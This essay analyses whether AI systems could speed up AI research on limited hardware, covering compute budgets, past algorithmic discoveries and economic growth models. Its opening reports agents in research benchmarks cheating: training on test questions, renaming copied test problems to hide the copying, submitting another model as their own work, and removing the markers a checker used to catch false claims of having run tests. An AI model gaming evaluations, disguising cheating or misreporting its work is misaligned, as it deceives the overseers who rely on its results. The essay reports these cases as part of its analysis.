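PostTrainBench barred agents from training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating, and it flagged 23 cases across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them. Opus 4.6, then the best agent, was flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it had renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training and submitted the developer's finished model.

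Runs that the checker flagged received the raw model's score, so the published averages should be mostly clean. I would still be a little careful with the result in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max beat Google. The same agent repeatedly trained on the answers to that test, because the public data set labels them as training data, and Rank and colleagues admit that their checker may miss cases.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run. When Zhang and colleagues set up a score to discourage this, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the false claims, without fixing the fault.

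An agent can also stray from its assigned task. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, from the chip company Cerebras, describes how staff left an agent running overnight to reduce a program's memory use. By morning, after twelve hours of computing, it had switched to a different question.

The usual remedy is to check results on fresh tests, on a larger model or with a second AI system, but each check takes computing power. Karpathy could confirm his 20 changes because he had an eight-chip server to train the larger network. On a single card, each of those two-hour runs would have taken around three days, even at the same efficiency.

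### Research without a score to aim at

Much of AI research has no single number to improve. Anthropic has tried a problem that falls between that kind of research and tasks with a clear score. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and methods were measured by how much of the gap they closed between training on poor supervision and training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. That sum would rent a server with eight H100 chips for about five weeks.

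The result is impressive for such a small budget. But people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and Anthropic says the method did not carry over cleanly to the models it sells.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research tasks that had no score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for renting chips. The agents had to produce papers fit for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

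The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small data sets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. The human reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

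Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had a similar outcome, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They failed because they could not tell when an approach was hopeless or when the evidence was too thin, and a larger budget would hardly have changed that. This supports the view that software, rather than hardware, is the limit. It gives little support to the idea that self-improvement could start at home, because the agents lacked the skill that a researcher with little computing power needs most.

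This skill seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had Claude models suggest the next step. A second Claude model, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human chose badly, so the result doesn't show that the models have better judgement than its staff. An agent with a single graphics card would need very good judgement, because it could test few ideas on anything larger than a toy model.

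## How much computing AI research uses

Estimates of the computing power used to develop a model usually cover only the final training run. Before that, developers test ideas in many smaller runs, generate training data and train models they never release. An AI improving itself would probably have to do much of this work too.

### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, using investor documents that journalists had seen. It concluded that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million.

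OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of its total research spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, but OpenAI has not published how much went to each. These figures are approximate because they come from documents dated September 2024, which include projections for the last months of the year.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. Two non-commercial projects have published their computing use in chip-hours.

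| Developer or model | Computing for research and development | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 9 million chip-hours | about 22%, without post-training |

The last row is the roughest because *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, compares the hours logged for the main training runs with the hours allocated to the project rather than the hours the project used. The first three rows measure spending, which overstates the experiments' share of operations because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run. If experiments kept the chips half as busy as final runs do, OpenAI's final runs would account for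 about 18 per cent of the operations instead of 10.

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best documented case. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 6.85 million H100-hours of development and 1.49 million H100-hours of final runs for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 68.5 per cent of the computing for pre-training and more than 91 per cent at every later stage. It took only about half the computing for an earlier set of the institute's models, which had fewer training stages. Each added stage has its own settings and data to test. According to a book on post-training published by Manning, developing a recipe can take up to 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few runs.

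An eight-chip server would take 98 years to do the computing used to develop OLMo 3, and one RTX 5090 would take nearly 4,000 years. These figures exclude another 4.9 million hours spent generating training data on a supercomputer with different chips. OLMo 3 was never the world's most capable model, and many of the methods its developers used were already public.

These totals show how much computing developers used when it was available. At $2 per chip-hour, OLMo 3's 8.34 million hours would cost about $17 million, one three-hundredth of OpenAI's budget, yet both projects used most of their computing for something other than final runs. Developers seem to divide their computing in roughly this way whatever their budget, so the ratio is weak evidence of the minimum that research needs. A company that pays its researchers very high salaries also has good reason to buy them more chips than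 they strictly need.

### What past discoveries needed

Records of past discoveries come closer to the minimum. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware where he could.

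About half of the improvements took no more operations than training GPT-2. About half could also have been made with no more than eight H100 chips, the most that counts as ordinary hardware. The table converts some of Barnett's figures into time at peak speed.

| Improvement | Year | FLOP used in the paper | One RTX 5090 | Eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 13 hours | 19 minutes |
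| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 days | 1.4 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 weeks | 22 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 17 years | 5 months |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 25 years | 7 months |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 61 years | 18 months |

The transformer is the best example for the view that ideas matter more than hardware. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together were less than half as fast as an RTX 5090. As discussed earlier, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain in efficiency up to 2023. The computing behind the transformer would take a modern graphics card two days, while the computing behind Chinchilla scaling would take it 17 years.

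The limit on hardware speed also matters less for a single machine than it seems. Barnett lists the hardware for only 23 of the 36 improvements, and 13 of those used less than eight H100s' worth. Of the ten that used more, eight are ways to divide a training run among many chips, which would be no use to an AI on one graphics card.

But newer improvements have taken far more computing. One RTX 5090 running at peak speed for a year could do the operations for 15 of the 27 improvements that needed a significant number of them. Of the eight improvements from 2024, it could do the operations for only one, a method for balancing work among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Barnett finds that the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold, while the computing a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If operations and hardware speed keep growing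 at these rates until 2028, the median improvement will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s.

Computing use may have increased because the easy discoveries are running out. It may also have increased because researchers use the machines they have, which fits Barnett's finding that papers from teams with faster hardware used more operations. Part of the increase may also come from differences in how much large-scale testing the papers include. Later teams showed that the transformer paper's design worked in very large models, and Barnett does not count their computing, whereas some of the newer papers include large tests of their own.

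His totals also leave out failed ideas and unpublished trial runs, so he calls them a lower bound on the computing researchers used. The discoveries could have required less than these totals, since a team with less hardware might have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ones sooner. The sample excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants such limits. His conclusion supports the idea that useful research could be done on one server. It is weaker support for the idea that a whole research programme could run on one, because the 36 improvements are the successes of thousands of teams worldwide, all trying things at once.

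### What the laboratories say AI now does

AI already speeds up some of this research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI told them that agents that can run code help train, evaluate and secure its models. Google said its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas.

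Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index Anthropic published in September 2026 of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the top level, no person is involved.

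Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached the top level. The index is a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. It also measures a share of the work rather than a share of the progress. If the quarter that Claude leads is routine, progress may depend mostly on the rest.

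OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

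This research happens in data centres. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Drawing on the public prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Much of this computing will serve customers, so only part of these sums will pay for research.

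Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second for a tenth of the day and spends the rest waiting for programs to finish, it writes about 430,000 tokens a day, close to the 500,000 that Chan and colleagues count as one expert researcher's working day. By that measure, the agents would equal about 26,000 researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. If tokens from today's agents were as useful as that conversion assumes, research at Anthropic should have become several times faster, provided it had enough computing for the extra experiments.

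### Has research become faster?

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. One reason may be that the remaining human work now limits how fast projects go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code used to take 40 per cent of a project's time and now takes none, the project still needs the other 60 per cent, so it goes only 1.7 times as fast.

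Evidence about OpenAI is similarly mixed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how far AI research is from an acceleration that would sustain itself without more staff or computing. In their model, this would require every one-point rise on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From the speedups that AI engineers report, they calculate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. They think the figure has been rising lately, so their estimate does not rule out such an acceleration soon.

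Engineers' reports are a poor basis for any such number. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge how far Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says its own studies show how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Companies may therefore be underestimating AI's effect on research as well as exaggerating it.

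*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay from Interconnects, suggests watching how companies use their chips. If a little more computing for research produced much faster progress, they would put research ahead of serving customers. The essay predicts the opposite, because leading laboratories are short of computing and use most of it for fairly well understood improvements to the next model. It therefore says they are unlikely to give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing. It gives the example of Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of its 400,000 chips, though Meta also needs chips for its other products.

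OpenAI spent almost three times as much on research computing as on inference in 2024, which doesn't fit the essay's argument well. But a company with fast-growing revenue may serve more customers to pay for later research, so a fall in research's share of computing spending would not prove that research was no longer worthwhile.

Even leading AI companies are short of computing. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But some kinds of research need less than others. Safety work received about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports the company's caution that such work can take a great deal of time without needing as much computing as training a leading model.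 An AI on a small machine would do best to look for problems of that sort, but it would still have to use the answers to build a better successor.

AI companies have not published most of the figures that would settle how much AI research depends on large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

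## Economic estimates: can research labour replace computing power?

To test whether progress in a field can speed itself up, economists compare how much research effort each advance adds with how much harder it makes the next one. Since 2025, several groups have applied this test to AI research on fixed hardware. They have to guess many of the numbers because companies publish so few, but their calculations show which guesses affect the result most.

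### A growth model for AI research

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Most of this work starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The number c is a constant. λ measures how well research divides among many people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software half as fast each time its efficiency doubles.

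With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The formula then becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is more than 1. The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling all the research done so far makes software 2.8 times as efficient, and the larger workforce more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

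### Estimates of the returns to research effort

If software has improved at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months, r is above 1 if research effort takes longer than six months to double.

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of language models. This lies between two other estimates: training efficiency doubles about every eight months, and the cost of running a model halves about every four, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Using the number of human researchers to measure effort, they concluded that r is probably above 1. Their doubling times for other programs range from 25 days for one that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. A survey of algorithms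 of all kinds found that nearly half the classes had hardly improved in decades, so a new kind of AI might not improve as fast as language models have.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r from publications in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two ranges start at about 0.7 and 0.4.

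Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and other versions of the model cap λ at 1. With the same r, the tenfold speedup takes nearly two years if λ is 1 and more than three and a half years if λ is 0.5.

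Publications are also a poor measure of research effort. The transformer uses a technique that came from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the relevant work. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, and Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing made up two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs by their shares of spending, and assuming that software improved threefold a year, gives an r of about 0.96. If software improved tenfold a year, the highest of the best guesses described earlier, r would be 2.0.

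So r could be above or below 1, depending mostly on how fast software has been improving. Chan and colleagues add that r would be lower on fixed hardware if some software gains depended on growing computing power. It would be higher if better post-training matters a lot, or if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### Adding experiments

The model so far leaves out experiments. To include them, let K be experimental compute and suppose that research effort is K^ε × L^(1−ε), which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. If companies divide their budgets to get the most research effort, ε is the share of research spending that goes to computing.

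If K is fixed, only part of research effort grows with A, and the condition for speeding up becomes:

r × (1 − ε) > 1

With r = 1.5 and ε = 2/3, the left side is 0.5, so progress slows. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes more than two years. If research needed no experiments, the ninth would take about three weeks.

All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1 when divided by three. In the calculation from OpenAI's inputs, software would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year for r(1 − ε) to exceed 1.

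Failing this test does not rule out a burst of progress, though. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 1,000. Research effort rises tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. Progress starts at ten times today's pace and gradually slows, but by the time it returns to today's pace, software is 1,000 times as efficient. This 1,000-fold gain takes about a year and a half, compared with almost four years at today's rate. Some people would call that an intelligence explosion even though the speed-up is temporary.

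### When extra researchers stop helping

The Cobb–Douglas function lets labour make up for any shortage of computing if there is enough of it. A more general version allows for a hard limit:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ determines how easily labour and computing replace each other. Economists usually instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes a Cobb–Douglas function with equal shares.

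If K is 1 and ρ is −0.2, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the formula approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. An unlimited number of researchers would therefore make progress at most about 32 times as fast. The table shows the speedup for several values of ρ, with λ set to 1.

| ρ | σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
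| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

These are speedups at today's level of software. Ideas still get harder to find, so progress slows again once it is near the limit. With ρ = −0.2, β = 2/3 and unlimited labour from the start, software improves about 180-fold before progress falls back to today's pace.

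Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put σ at 0.7, which would limit the speedup to about sixfold. In a note on compute bottlenecks for Forethought, Davidson reports that other economic studies put ρ between roughly −1.2 and −0.15, and most of that range would rule out a large explosion.

### What four laboratories' choices suggest

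Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee. If not, that ratio should have changed little.

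The companies did use far more computing per employee, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, labour can replace computing well enough that the condition goes back to r > 1.

Researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, which have been growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of a single operation fell. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not increase research output unless the number of experiments also grows.

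If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require each advance to make the next one easier even for a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

The data cannot show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers do not separate researchers from everyone else. The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second estimate is meant to measure how companies responded when experiments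 became more expensive.

The estimate of 2.58 uses somewhat better data but also has a problem. If only total computing mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly. Both results are therefore weak evidence. Better records of how companies divided their computing would help more than another formula.

### Arguments against a compute bottleneck

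Davidson thinks studies of other industries make computing look like more of a bottleneck than it would be. These studies usually measure what happens within a few years, when a factory with twice the workers still has the same machines. Over longer periods, companies reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of σ are closer to 1. Very fast artificial researchers might reorganise their work in days.

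The studies also cover cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold, whereas automated AI research would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They count workers but don't account for differences in ability. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. The sample is small, but their guess fits the common view that choosing the right experiment matters more than running many.

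Davidson's strongest argument is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so a fixed supply of chips does not fix the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version contains the reply that if researchers must work near the frontier, and they use better software to train a more capable frontier model, the experiments grow with the model and their number stays the same. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. That depends on how well small tests predict large results, as discussed earlier.

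Davidson also thinks a limit below 10 is implausible, and finds one below 30 hard to believe. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could improve every part of its software, plan each experiment better and stop bad ones early. It could also pick whichever kind of research needs the least computing, since only one kind has to work. He admits that sceptics can accept a low limit. His figure comes from reasoning and from asking people in the field, because nobody has ever had unlimited brilliant researchers.

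He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so he concludes that computing power would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. The table suggests it could do so sooner. If the 20 million artificial researchers that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run replace 2,000 human ones, labour rises 10,000-fold at once. With ρ = −0.2, the speedup is then about 15-fold, nearly half the maximum, before the new researchers have improved anything. With ρ = 0, it is 100-fold.

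Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

### How long each round takes

The growth formula treats improvement as continuous, so with r above 1 it predicts infinite efficiency at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen, but the formula can still exaggerate how sudden an explosion would be. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, adds the time between one AI system and the better one it builds.

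If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. It could do so only if the rounds shortened quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds that start at one year and halve in length each time would all fit into two years, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would together take infinitely long.

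Progress can still be extremely fast without this. Suppose each round takes three months, and the software's efficiency is multiplied by 2 in the first round, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. After a year, the software is almost 33,000 times as efficient. So Ord's argument counts against a literal singularity but not against an intelligence explosion. It also raises the practical question of how short a round can get. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs now take three months or more, and they found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress.

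Ord also points out that when A measures efficiency, the standard model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. He thinks this makes the model something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming cleverer.

### Doing more of the work, or doing it more cheaply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates gains in AI capability from gains in efficiency. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the world's best AI researcher, which seems wrong. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Better capability lets AI do more of these tasks, and better efficiency lets the same amount of computing power do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

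An intelligence explosion requires AI both to learn new research tasks and to need less computing power for each task. If AI only becomes more efficient, the people who do the remaining tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the fixed capacity of the existing chips is spread over more and more of them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether research speeds up.

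Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and took the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli repeated the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, and an intelligence explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases. When efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of cases, there was never an explosion. When it was in the fastest fifth, there was one 85 per cent of the time.

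Tadepalli's model includes only the computing that runs the artificial researchers. It leaves out the computing they need for experiments and for training new models, which is what the dispute over bottlenecks is about. If either kind runs short, the overall chance of an explosion is lower than 49 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a threshold for self-sustaining progress without describing research task by task. Research productivity must rise by 15 per cent for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that the returns to research effort are about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is around 15 per cent a point.

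Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate that AI currently adds 9 per cent on reports from Anthropic's engineers, who said they had become four times as productive while Claude models gained 16 points. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the estimate falls to 4 per cent.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research double and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself depends on the assumed rate of software progress, as does Tadepalli's result.

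More copies of today's agents may also add less than these models imply. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Each further 1 per cent gain from human labour cost about $2,500. Better agents would presumably level off later, but the result is a reason not to count every 500,000 tokens as a researcher's day.

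### Software and hardware together

In reality the stock of hardware would not stay fixed for long. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which help to make better AI. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) modelled several such feedback loops at once and found, according to Chan and colleagues, that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

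Because the loops reinforce each other, they can sustain themselves together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of three loops add up, and the total has to exceed 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, two loops through spending on computing and data, with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, would bring the total to 1.1. However, the hardware side is slower because factories and data centres take years to build.

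Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with an explosion driven by software. They think diminishing returns probably would not prevent one, though the data are limited, and they find the evidence on computing power mixed. They also note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Their conclusion is reasonable for the case they consider, a company with a large data centre.

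### The same model with a millionth of the computing

To apply the model to a home computer, suppose that 2,000 human researchers at a leading company now double software efficiency every 4.5 months, and that AI takes over their work. All of the company's computing power would run 20 million AI researchers, but a millionth of it would run only 20, and they would also have only a millionth of the computing power for experiments.

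Neither r nor σ depends directly on the amount of computing. If r is above 1 in a data centre and labour is all that matters, r is also above 1 on a graphics card, and progress there will eventually speed up. Only the starting speed differs. The table shows how long the first doubling takes under different assumptions about experiments.

| What research needs | Data centre, λ = 1 | Data centre, λ = 0.5 | A millionth, λ = 1 | A millionth, λ = 0.5 |
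|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 20 minutes | 1.4 days | 38 years | 4 years |
| Cobb–Douglas, two-thirds computing | 6 days | 1 month | 17,000 years | 80 years |
| Limited substitution, ρ = −0.2 | 9 days | 5 weeks | 24,000 years | 100 years |

These figures are not forecasts, and the extreme ones are absurd. Nobody could double the efficiency of AI software in 20 minutes, because a single useful experiment takes longer. The 17,000-year figure is also implausible, since one machine with eight old chips was enough for the experiments in the original transformer paper. With λ = 1, the formula implies that a millionth of the labour and computing produces a millionth of the progress, but small groups have often produced far more than their share.

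A lower λ allows for this, because large groups then waste much of their effort, but it also weakens the case for an explosion in a data centre. For the small machine to double its software's efficiency within a year under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, λ would have to be below about 0.1. The 20 million researchers in the data centre would then speed up progress by only about a third. Assuming that the amount of research hardly matters therefore does not lead to an explosion at home. The artificial researchers there would have to be much better than those in the data centre, or know a method that the data centre lacks.

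Returns to research effort may be lower on a small machine. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software progress is 2.1-fold a year for large training runs and 1.6-fold for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. If research effort grew equally fast for both, an r of 1.5 at the larger size would correspond to about 0.95 at the smaller one, just too low for progress to speed up. Researchers who looked for methods suited to small runs might do better.

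Whitfill and Wu's second version is more favourable to small machines because it counts experiments relative to the largest model a developer trains. If an AI on a graphics card tries to improve only models that the card can train, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as a data centre can, because its experiments and final training runs are both a million times smaller. It would be short of researchers, though, and the models it could train would be far weaker. It could not replace itself with one of them until training had become vastly more efficient.

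If the AI instead tried to train a successor of its own size, each of Ord's rounds would be very long. A training run that takes three months in a data centre would take 250,000 years on a millionth of the hardware. Fine-tuning and better tools would shorten the rounds for as long as they kept working.

The formula also assumes that the number of researchers can shrink smoothly, which isn't true on real computers. If one copy of the AI needs more memory than the card has, the card can't run any researchers, whatever the value of r.

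Finally, the owner of a small machine can also use other people's discoveries, which raise A for everyone who can get hold of them. In the most favourable case in the table, with labour only and λ = 0.5, the card's researchers work at a tenth of the pace of today's human researchers. Nearly all the improvement in its software would therefore still come from elsewhere, and in that sense r on the card would hardly matter.

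An AI that succeeded on a small machine could also earn the money to expand. Twenty expert researchers paid $200,000 a year each would together earn $4 million a year, enough to buy about 2,000 more graphics cards at the launch price. An AI that could do their work could soon pay for much more than ordinary hardware, unless a data centre was already selling the same work for less.
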